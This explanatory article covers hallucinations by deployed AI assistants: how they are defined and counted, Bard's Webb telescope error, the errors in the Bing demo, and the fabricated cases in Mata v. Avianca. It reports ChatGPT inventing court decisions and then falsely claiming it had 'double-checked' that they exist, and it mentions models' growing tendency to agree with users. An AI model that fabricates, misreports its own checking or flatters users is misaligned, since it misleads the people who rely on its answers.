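# High-profile hallucination failures of deployed AI assistants, 2023 to 2025

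## What hallucination means and how it is counted

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model, a program trained to predict text, presents as fact. Companies use these models to build assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini (launched as Bard), which answer the public's questions with or without a web search. Several hallucinations of these assistants became famous between 2023 and 2025. Bard's launch material contained an error about a space telescope, ChatGPT invented court decisions that lawyers then cited to a judge, and Google's search page recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. Developers have replaced the underlying models many times since, and close observers disagree about whether the problem shrank with each release.

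### How a fluent falsehood comes about

A language model learns from a very large body of text which pieces of text tend to follow others. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press that models are "sort of designed to predict the next word" and that she expected them to do it inaccurately at some rate (O'Brien 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*).

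This basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts. When the training text repeats a fact thousands of times, the likely continuation is usually the true one. But the model also learns what answers of that kind look like, so it can make up a plausible one when the fact is rare. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. His birthday is in autumn. They also asked three assistants for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All the titles and years were plausible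 but wrong.

True and false details also appear together in the same output. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, examined a short biography of the actor Harry Shearer in one of Google's AI search summaries. The summary correctly said that Shearer played the bassist in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it called him British (he is American) and named the character David Stanhill, who does not exist in the film. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus attributes the nationality error to how often words for actors and comedians occur near the word "British", which makes "British actor" a probable phrase regardless of Shearer's nationality. This is a conjecture about one output, though it fits the general mechanism.

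The linguist Emily Bender went further in O'Brien's report, saying that language models only ever make things up and that when the result is correct, "that is by chance". This seems too strong. A model that correctly answers most of a set of hard questions has picked up a great deal of information from its training text. But the same procedure does produce both the right answers and the wrong ones, so nothing marks the wrong ones as wrong.

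Readers appear to notice deceptive presentation when asked about it. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, had 193 people write prompts meant to provoke hallucinations and then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The average scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for ease of checking sources, and only 0.09 for freedom from deceptive presentation. These scores are impressions, since nobody checked whether the answers were true. But earlier experiments that Müller and colleagues review found that people rely too much on confidently worded errors, and that they get worse at checking a claim when the model helping them is convincingly wrong.

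### Invented, relayed and withheld answers

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Müller and colleagues cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. Some philosophers reject the term because it suggests a mistaken perception, when in their view the model produces text without regard to whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, and note that others use it for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. If a model repeats a plausible falsehood from its training data, the output is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

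A confident fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents something, such as the bassist David Stanhill or a court case, and reports it with no sign of doubt. A relayed error is a false statement that the assistant took from a real source, such as a joke on a forum. Both mislead the user equally, but a relayed error comes from failing to judge a source, whereas a fabrication has no source at all. Reducing one kind of failure therefore does not necessarily reduce the other.

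Retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents and giving them to the model before it answers, has made relayed errors more important. CASMI, a research centre on machine intelligence at Northwestern University, compares a language model to a skilled copywriter whose press releases read well but contain errors. More writing lessons will not help, because the copywriter needs to be given the facts. The analogy explains why developers turned to retrieval. It also shows retrieval's weakness, since a copywriter given wrong facts will repeat them. Müller and colleagues conclude from the literature that retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. They add that showing a link is easier than checking one, so a list of sources can increase a reader's trust more than it increases the answer's reliability. An answer with links is therefore grounded only if the linked sources support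 its claims.

A model can also decline to answer or say "I don't know", which is called abstention. Whether it abstains at the right moments depends partly on calibration, or how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. According to research that Müller and colleagues summarise, larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, the user sees only the model's answer, not these probabilities.

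### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Testers publish two different figures under the name "hallucination rate". Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 10, so its accuracy is 60%. The first figure is the wrong-answer share, which is the wrong answers divided by all the questions, or 30%. The second figure covers only the 40 questions the model did not get right. It gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 30 of those, or 75%.

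The two can move in opposite directions. Imagine two possible successors to this model, one that has learned more facts and one that has learned only to abstain more often:

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% |
| Successor with more knowledge | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% |
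| Successor with more abstention | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 25% |

The more knowledgeable successor gives far fewer wrong answers than the original, so its users meet fewer falsehoods. It also almost never admits ignorance, less often even than before. Someone who calls it more honest because its wrong-answer share fell has confused knowing more with being candid about what one does not know. The more abstaining successor has the better claim to the word, and a test that reports only accuracy would show no change from the original. (The last column is itself a rough guide to guessing, because some of the right answers may be lucky guesses too.)

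This ambiguity does the most harm in short-answer tests of factual knowledge. SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In its system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a model, OpenAI has generally given the hallucination rate on such tests as a share of all questions. For its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, instead divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct. News reports seldom explain the difference. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that a Google model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on AA-Omniscience, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. By the company's definition, the model would be wrong on at most about 2.3 questions in every hundred. This misreading makes Google's model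 look worse than it is, and it can turn a modest number of errors into an alarming percentage when a model rarely abstains.

Other tests count claims or summaries instead of questions. FActScore, which Müller and colleagues describe, breaks a long answer into single factual claims and checks each against a reference work, so one biography can add dozens of supported claims and a handful of unsupported ones to the count. Summarising tests supply a document and typically count the summaries that contain something the document does not support. Marcus cites a test of 60 questions about CNN articles in which models had hallucination rates between 15% and 60% even though they were given the articles. He calls even the best of these results pathetic for an open-book exam. Open-book results are not comparable with those from a closed-book test, where the model has to answer from what it learned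 in training.

### Two claims about the record

Accounts of the years since 2023 differ on whether AI assistants steadily became more honest, in the sense that each new chat model fabricated less than the one before. According to one account they did, while according to the other, fabrication persisted or came back after it had declined.

Optimists made their case early, mostly through forecasts. In June 2023, a computer scientist asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about hallucinations during a talk at a university in New Delhi. Altman thought the company would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would then stop talking about it. O'Brien reports that he also told the audience he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did.

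In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, posted that hallucinations "will be largely eliminated by 2025". The post is listed in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, a forum thread opened by Leong (2023), which notes that he added a clarification. On 12 October 2023 he said in an interview that "probably in the next two years, I think we're going to largely eliminate hallucinations" (The Economic Club of New York, 2023). This moves the deadline to the autumn of 2025, if "by 2025" meant the start of that year. Others predicted faster progress. The headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) gives the view of a former Google researcher. By Marcus's account in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn,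 offered in 2023 to bet him any sum that hallucinations would disappear within three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told reporters that the company's latest models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to Benzinga. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he made the comparison at two events that month and limited it to well-defined factual settings. Because he was comparing models with humans, his claim could hold even if the newest model were worse than the one before it. None of these three executives promised improvement at every release, though a reader might infer that from a run of confident forecasts and product launches.

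Marcus, by contrast, had been complaining about such errors for 22 years by August 2023, when he wrote that "people keep promising the solution is nigh, and it never happens". He argued in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that the technology rests on "autocompletion, not factuality". After Suleyman told a TED audience in 2024 that a fix would come soon, Marcus objected that the talk gave no hint of how. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he said with high confidence that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". He wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. Marcus (2026) has since softened a little, allowing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that "there is an argument that things are improving", but he doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the money invested.

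Bender told O'Brien "This isn't fixable", citing a mismatch between what the technology does and what companies propose to use it for. She accepted that developers might tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining failures to concern more obscure matters, where a reader is less likely to notice them. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) partly blames developers, who could do more to limit the problem but have put speed and scale first.

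Many of these claims are compatible. If a model's wrong-answer share fell from 30% to 3%, Altman could correctly say that the problem was in a much better place, and Marcus could correctly say that nobody had solved it. Comparing releases makes the disagreement testable. The strong optimistic claim fails if a new model fabricates more than its predecessor under the same conditions. The claim that hallucination persists is hard to refute if it means only that some fabrication remains, so it is more useful to test whether the rate stayed high or went back up.

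A list of incidents, however long, cannot show whether an assistant has become more reliable. If an assistant fabricates in one out of a hundred answers and gives a million answers a day, it produces 10,000 fabrications a day. If a later version fabricates in one out of a thousand answers but gives a hundred million a day, it produces 100,000. The public then has ten times as many failures to find, even though the model fabricates a tenth as often. The number of known cases can also change because journalists tire of the subject or courts start looking harder, even if the model stays the same.

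To distinguish between the claims, researchers need to repeat the same test across successive releases, with the same questions, grading and access to web search, and report wrong answers and abstentions separately. Müller and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions never matches what a particular user will ask, and that developers can optimise for it directly. Still, such comparisons can show some weaknesses improving while others get worse. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, Губайловский reports that Stanford researchers followed the known weaknesses of language models over several years. They found that the newest models almost never invented references to non-existent papers, a clear form of confident fabrication, but that three other weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with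 whatever the user says.

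## Google Bard's wrong answer about the James Webb telescope, February 2023

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on Monday 6 February 2023. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, Google's language model, and drew "on information from the web to provide fresh, high-quality responses". Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, and the public would have to wait some weeks. He also promised AI features in Google's search results, which produced well-known errors in 2024.

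The post and a tweet from Google included a short animation in which a user asks Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they can tell a nine-year-old about. Bard gives three. One is that the telescope spotted some galaxies nicknamed "green peas" in 2023, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). The last is that the telescope took "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our ...", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google's Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment*.

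Astronomers objected on Twitter. According to The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023), the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay wrote that he was sure Bard would be impressive, but that the claim was wrong and that such chatbots are often "very confidently" wrong. Bruce Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, described himself as "someone who imaged an exoplanet 14 years before JWST was launched" and suggested that Google find a better example. The Daily Dot reported that another astronomer, who admitted to nitpicking, told his followers that every fact in the answer was wrong.

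Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in OpenAI model, on Tuesday 7 February. Reuters reported Bard's mistake on Wednesday, hours before Google held an event in Paris. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan presented Bard there as the future of the company, according to Reuters reporter Coulter.

A Google spokesperson said the same day that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. The spokesperson added that outside feedback and internal testing would ensure that Bard's responses met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". That sentence had appeared almost word for word in Pichai's announcement two days earlier, a few lines below the animation containing the mistake.

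### What the telescopes had photographed

The first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, came from the Very Large Telescope in Chile, years before Webb launched in 2021. *Is This Speck of Light an Exoplanet?*, a September 2004 press release from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which operates the telescope, reported a faint object near a young brown dwarf, a body too small to shine as a normal star does. It left open whether the object was a planet. The astronomers took new images early the next year and confirmed in April 2005 that the object was a giant planet orbiting the dwarf. ESO announced the result in *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005). NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) lists the planet as the first exoplanet to be directly imaged.

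Google did not explain in its statement where Bard's claim came from, so the source can only be inferred, but a good candidate is a post NASA published on 1 September 2022. It begins "For the first time, astronomers have used NASA's James Webb Space Telescope" and goes on to say that they used it to take a direct image of a planet outside our solar system (NASA, 2022). This was Webb's first such image. Bard named the same telescope and described the planet in nearly the same way, but said the image was the first taken by any telescope.

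If this is what happened, the model dropped a qualification while rewording a true statement, an error that access to the right web page doesn't prevent. This would fit neither of the two kinds of error set out earlier. It wouldn't be a relayed error, because NASA's post was correct, and it wouldn't be a complete invention, because Webb had photographed a planet.

Some commentators defended the sentence. Adam Pease's *Exploring Google Bard's Botched Demo* called it "technically correct" if "a planet" means one particular planet that Webb was the first to photograph. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* named the planet, HIP 65426 b, and said nobody had imaged it before. But according to NASA's post, astronomers discovered HIP 65426 b with the Very Large Telescope in 2017 and imaged it then, at shorter wavelengths. It would also have been wrong to say that Webb took the first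 pictures of an exoplanet from space, because the Hubble telescope had already photographed others. And Bard's next sentence was about "these distant worlds" in general, so a parent was unlikely to read the claim as being about one planet.

### The $100 billion

Bove wrote in *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023) on Wednesday afternoon that Bard had "already cost the company $100 billion in market value". NPR published Olson's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023) on Thursday.

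The figure of $100 billion is about right for the day's fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) reports that the shares dropped by as much as 9% during trading. They closed 7.7% down (Valetkevitch, 2023). The company had been worth a little under $1.4 trillion, so the loss was slightly more than $100 billion.

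Several outlets misreported the fall in Alphabet's share price. Quartz reported that the shares closed down 9%. Olson wrote that they had recovered by the close, perhaps because Coulter and Bensinger had described them as roughly flat in after-hours trading, which means only that they fell no further that evening. In March, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) put the loss in market value at $100 million.

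It is much harder to say how much of the fall the telescope error caused. Part of it had nothing to do with Google, since the Nasdaq index lost 1.7% that day after Federal Reserve officials said more interest rate rises were coming. If Alphabet had fallen only as much as the index, its loss would have been just over a fifth as large. Even this overstates the market's part, because Alphabet was itself the biggest drag on the index.

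The rest of the loss is specific to Alphabet. Coulter and Bensinger attribute the loss to both the inaccurate answer and a company event that "failed to dazzle". Google's presentation gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of its search engine, while Microsoft had announced the day before that its own version was already available. Quartz quotes a reporter at the Paris event who thought the Bard segment felt like a last-minute addition. Investors could have heard about both the error and the event by 11:26 a.m. in New York, when 9to5Google recorded the 9% drop, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

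Alphabet's shares fell by as much as another 5.1% on Thursday, bringing the two-day loss to about $170 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023). The article mentions no second error. It contrasts the first day's fall with the smaller 2.8% drop that followed Alphabet's disappointing earnings, and concludes that investors now cared a great deal about who was winning in AI. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Coulter and Bensinger that Google had been slow to put AI into search and posted a wrong answer because it was scrambling to catch up.

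The most plausible reading seems to be that the error frightened investors as a sign that Google was behind and hurrying, since a false statement about a telescope costs an advertising company almost nothing directly. If so, the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value mostly reflects that fear, not the severity of the hallucination. Investors had other reasons for fear that day, and nobody has isolated how much of the fall the error alone would have caused.

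### One answer from an unreleased product

The advertisement is very weak evidence about Bard's reliability. 9to5Google noted that it was the only explicit example of Bard's output that Google had shown. A single wrong answer can't establish a usable error rate, and there was no earlier version of Bard to compare it with.

Someone at Google presumably picked this answer to make the product look good, so it was not a random sample, and an error should have been less likely. The error got through anyway, which suggests that whoever picked the answer judged it by how well it read, as many parents would have. Olson reports that social media users quickly pointed out that Google could have checked the claim by googling it. The case is therefore better evidence of Google's failure to check the answer than of how often LaMDA fabricated.

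The Daily Dot reported that ChatGPT did not make the same mistake when given the question, but this does not show that Bard's competition was better. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, as the Australian Computer Society noted in its account of the affair, so it did not include any announcement of Webb's 2022 picture of an exoplanet.

At a Google company meeting on 2 March, which Mollman (2023) describes in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, an employee called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked "What really happened?" Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, answered that "Bard has not launched". This was true, and no member of the public had received the wrong answer by asking Bard, but the advertisement had more than a million views on Twitter. Krawczyk also said that "Bard is not search", although the advertisement had shown somebody using it to look up facts.

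When Google opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, Pichai told employees that about 80,000 of their colleagues and 10,000 trusted testers had tried it. He also warned them that "things will go wrong", as Prakash reports. In April he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that nobody in the field had solved hallucination. By July Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google's British business, was describing Bard as "not really the place that you go to search for specific information" and advising users to check its answers with an ordinary search engine, according to Fortune (2023). Her description was more candid than Google's promise of groundedness less than six months earlier, but it is not evidence that the model had become more or less accurate.

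### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft's presentation of Bing on 7 February contained more mistakes than Google's advertisement, but hardly anyone noticed for several days. According to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*, Microsoft had recorded the searches the day before, so it too had time to check them. The independent researcher Dmitri Brereton later checked them and published the results in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), which Popular Science's *Microsoft's take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy* dates to the following Monday.

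Two of Bing's answers came with links but were not grounded. In one, Bing listed noise and a short cord among the drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner for pet hair. Brereton opened the article Bing cited and found neither complaint, and the vacuum in the article is cordless. He later added that a corded version exists under the same name, so Bing may have mixed up the two products. In the other answer, a list of bars in Mexico City, Bing stated that one bar had no ratings or reviews yet, when it had 500 on Google.

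The worst errors were in a summary of the quarterly results of Gap, the clothing company. Companies often publish two versions of such figures, one as reported and one adjusted to leave out unusual gains and costs. Bing presented all of these as adjusted:

| Gap, third quarter of 2022 | Bing's summary | Reported | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Fall in merchandise margin, in percentage points | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
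| Operating margin | 5.9% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.77 | $0.71 |

Bing then compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, and got Lululemon's gross margin, operating margin and earnings per share wrong as well, even though it could consult sources while answering.

Brereton overstated his case in places. He wrote that Bing's operating margin of 5.9% was "completely made up", and the newsletter Smoking Robot's *AI Fighter Jets, Viral Lies, Elon, and more* objected. Gap's operating income of $186 million included a $53 million charge for its Yeezy clothing line, and adding that back does give 5.9% of sales. But the income also included an $83 million gain from the sale of a British distribution centre, according to Midland's *Paper Clips*. Gap's own adjustment removes that gain too, which leaves 3.9%. Bing's figure could be a half-finished adjustment or a coincidence,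 but it would mislead an investor either way. The newsletter offers no derivation for the $0.42.

Brereton also corrected a figure that was probably right. He wrote that the adjusted merchandise margin (roughly, what remains of sales after the cost of the clothes) had fallen by 4.8 points, but Fibre2Fashion gives that as the reported, unadjusted fall. FashionUnited's *Gap posts profit as Q3 sales increase* puts the adjusted fall in gross margin at 3.2 points, and Midland gives a half-point improvement in rent and similar costs on the same basis. The merchandise margin must therefore have fallen by 3.7 points, as in Bing's summary.

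Even after these deductions, Bing made more errors than Bard, and a user could have lost money by relying on them. They were also much harder to spot. An astronomer could refute Bard's sentence from memory, but checking Bing's claims required a company's accounts and some arithmetic, which Brereton himself got partly wrong. By the time he published, Bard's mistake had already been linked to a fall in Alphabet's share price and fitted a story about Google rushing to catch up.

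Kelly covered Brereton's findings for CNN, and in Fortune, Gordon (2023) compared them with Google's losses. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, holds only one report on the Bing demonstration (*Incident 504*), written by Brereton himself, but 14 on Bard's advertisement. The archive clearly misses some coverage, so these counts are only a rough guide to how well known each error became. Microsoft's shares had risen 4.2% on the day of the demonstration, before anyone had checked its numbers.

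## The invented court decisions in Mata v. Avianca, 2023

In February 2023, New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would help a client, and it made some up. His colleague Peter LoDuca filed a brief citing them on 1 March, and neither man told the court that they came from ChatGPT until 25 May. Unlike the Bard advertisement, this case involved a member of the public using a released product for real work, and his conversation with ChatGPT is in the court record. The fullest account is the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* by P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in the case, dated 22 June 2023.

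### A lawsuit that came too late

Schwartz's client, Roberto Mata, was flying from El Salvador to New York in August 2019 when an Avianca employee hit his left knee with a metal serving cart. Mata sued the airline in July 2020, but it had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, and American law automatically halts, or "stays", lawsuits against a bankrupt company. After Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop the suit, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022.

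By then almost two and a half years had passed since the flight. Under Article 35 of the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, the right to damages "shall be extinguished" if the passenger does not sue within two years (quoted in Ninth Circuit, 2016). Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the claim on this ground.

The brief of 1 March, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), argued that New York's own three-year limit applied and that the bankruptcy had "tolled" the treaty's limit, meaning that the clock had stopped while the stay was in force. The federal court for the Eastern District of New York had already rejected the tolling argument in *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014). It held that American Airlines' bankruptcy stay had not given extra time to a passenger who had flown to Jamaica and sued too late.

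Schwartz wrote the brief, but LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Schwartz had about thirty years' experience, almost all of it in state courts, and didn't know this area of law. His lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), explained in *Memorandum of Law* how he came to use ChatGPT. His firm subscribed to the legal database Fastcase, but a billing error had cut off its searches of federal cases, and the firm did not pay for the more expensive Westlaw or LexisNexis. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his college-aged children and had read articles praising AI tools for lawyers.

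Steven Schwartz told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine", as Weiser and Schweber (2023) reported in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*. The mistake matters because a search engine finds documents rather than writing them, so someone who thinks he is using one will ask whether a case helps him, not whether it exists. ChatGPT's home page warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Maulsby and colleagues objected that this is true of almost any web search, and that it would not lead a reasonable person to expect entire invented cases. They have a point about the wording, but a lawyer is supposed to read the cases he cites, wherever he found them.

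### The prompts in order

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. According to Castel, ChatGPT described the treaty, time limits and the bankruptcy stay in general terms and said the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued. It then stated that a bankruptcy does toll the limit, but its reply cited no cases.

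ChatGPT began inventing cases when Schwartz next asked it to "provide case law in support" of the same proposition. It replied that several American courts had ruled this way and listed three examples, with citations, summaries and long, very favourable quotations. Schwartz asked for "specific holdings in federal cases", then typed "show me more cases", and later "give me some cases" in which the convention had allowed tolling. Castel wrote that ChatGPT complied with these requests "by making them up". When Schwartz asked to see a particular decision, ChatGPT began its reply with "Certainly!" and gave what it called a brief excerpt.

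In all the prompts that Castel quotes, the lawyer asked for only one side. He first asked for an argument without asking whether it was right, and in the later prompts he assumed that supporting decisions existed. An accurate reply would have had to reject that assumption, and perhaps mention that at least one court had ruled the other way.

Lawyers routinely search for cases that support one side. On an ordinary database this does little harm, because a search for a case that doesn't exist returns no results. The wording of the prompts can explain why the invented decisions all favoured Mata, but not why ChatGPT invented them. If Schwartz had asked neutrally whether a bankruptcy extends the limit, his prompt would have allowed for an answer like the one in *Ireland*, but ChatGPT might still have invented a decision for each side.

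The invented decisions closely matched the situation of LoDuca's client. LoDuca quoted a passage from a supposed appeals court decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, in which the airline goes bankrupt and the passengers sue within three years of the accident but after the treaty's limit has run out. Mata was in the same position. In the passage, the airline goes bankrupt in 1998 and the passengers sue in 2001. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman* in 1996, and that case had nothing to do with bankruptcy.

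Castel later ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions cited in the brief. Six were complete inventions, and *Zicherman* did not exist in the form cited. The other two were real, and Schwartz testified that ChatGPT had given him those as well, but Castel found that they did not support the points the brief cited them for. Fabrication was common in this conversation, but we can't infer a general error rate from it. Schwartz kept asking for precedents on an obscure point where there may have been none to find, and a model that rarely declines to answer will do especially badly on such questions.

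### Inside the Varghese decision

Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. Castel looked for them too, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz printed the two real decisions from Fastcase. According to Maulsby and colleagues, he went back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six, and it produced them.

LoDuca filed the opinions on 25 April. In the covering affidavit, *Response in Opposition to Motion* (2023), he swore that they might not be complete "but only what is made available by online database", which he did not name. The programmer Simon Willison noticed, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, that the first five exhibits showed an arrow from ChatGPT's interface.

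The decision that mattered most to Mata's argument was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. The brief had cited it as "925 F.3d 1339", which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, where such rulings appear. From a distance it looks right, as it has a docket number in the usual format and a panel of three real judges. Castel checked these details one by one:

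| Detail in the fake decision | What Castel found |
|---|---|
| Docket number 18-13694 | Belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| 925 F.3d 1339 | Leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different appeals court |
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |
| Cites *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* | No such case; the citation leads to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |
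| Cites *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines* | No such case; two brief orders in other cases appear there |
| Cites *In re Rimstat* | A real case, but about punishing lawyers for misconduct |

Even the inclusion of a judge from the wrong court was not an obvious mistake. Maulsby and colleagues pointed out that the asterisk beside Higginbotham's name could suggest a judge visiting from another court.

The decision's account of the case is much less convincing. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who complains that the airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. After losing in the lower court, he files for one kind of bankruptcy as a tactic, but the decision later refers to a different kind. The airline has also gone bankrupt, in China. The text suddenly mentions arbitration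 and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

He also checked a dozen decisions that *Varghese* cites. Six do not exist, at least as cited. The other six are real and correctly named and cited, but they do not contain the words quoted from them or do not support the point. The second kind of error is harder to catch because someone who looks up the citation will find a real case and may check no further.

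The other fakes had similar faults. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies a treaty on international flights to a crash between Denver and Colorado Springs. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, supposedly from a court in the District of Columbia, confuses the District with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent. The Washington mistake was already in the brief that LoDuca filed on 1 March, which described that court as approving of a claim filed "in state court in Washington". Reading the documents would have been enough to find these errors, whereas finding Bing's errors about Gap's accounts took arithmetic.

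Castel refers to the program only as ChatGPT, without giving a version. Maulsby and colleagues date the research to February, and Weiser and Schweber date the release of GPT-4 to mid-March, so the cases in the brief came from an earlier model, presumably GPT-3.5. The copies made in April could have come from either model.

On 27 May Willison tried to make ChatGPT 3.5 expand the *Varghese* citation into a full case and found it surprisingly difficult. One prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake summary and sometimes an apology that it could find no information. He wondered whether the April copies were a deliberate attempt to cover up an innocent mistake. In June Maulsby and colleagues reported that Schwartz's original questions now produced answers with substantial disclaimers, which he had not received when he first asked them.

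There is little evidence that OpenAI had made the product less likely to mislead users within four months. Willison's results show that the same prompt could succeed one moment and fail the next, and a response with a disclaimer can still contain an invented case. Schwartz's lawyers also had an interest in showing that he had received less warning than later users.

### Whether Varghese was a real case

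Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and replied that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave a similar assurance about the other cases.

Willison found this answer more infuriating than the invented cases. ChatGPT had no way of double-checking anything, so the check it reported was also invented. He suggested that "yes, I double-checked" is just a common reply to that sort of question in the text that models learn from.

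Schwartz gave two different accounts of this exchange. In his affidavit of 25 May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached undated screenshots of the conversation, which gave the impression that the exchange had reassured him before he filed. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he had asked only after 4 May, when Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. By then, Schwartz said, he strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and the answer confirmed to him that ChatGPT was replying without regard for the truth.

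His lawyers' memorandum is inconsistent about when he questioned ChatGPT. Maulsby and colleagues first wrote that he did so after the May order, to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him. Several pages later they wrote that when he received the assurance he "did not think he needed to doubt" it. If the declaration of 6 June is correct, the brief and the fake copies had already been filed by then, so the assurance did not cause either filing. The model still repeated a falsehood when a user questioned it directly. Castel did not determine when the exchange took place, but he counted the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith.

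### What the lawyers had to answer for

ChatGPT invented the decisions, wrote out their text on request and said they were real. The lawyers were responsible for checking them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he believes its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty lasts as long as the lawyer relies on the paper. Judge Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but Rule 11 makes no exception for research done with one.

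Because Castel raised the matter of sanctions himself, the law allowed a penalty only for bad faith, not for carelessness. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief without punishment, a chance they did not get here. Maulsby and colleagues argued that bad faith meant actually knowing that the cases were fake, and that Schwartz did not know. They added that no lawyer would attempt a fraud that was sure to be discovered so quickly.

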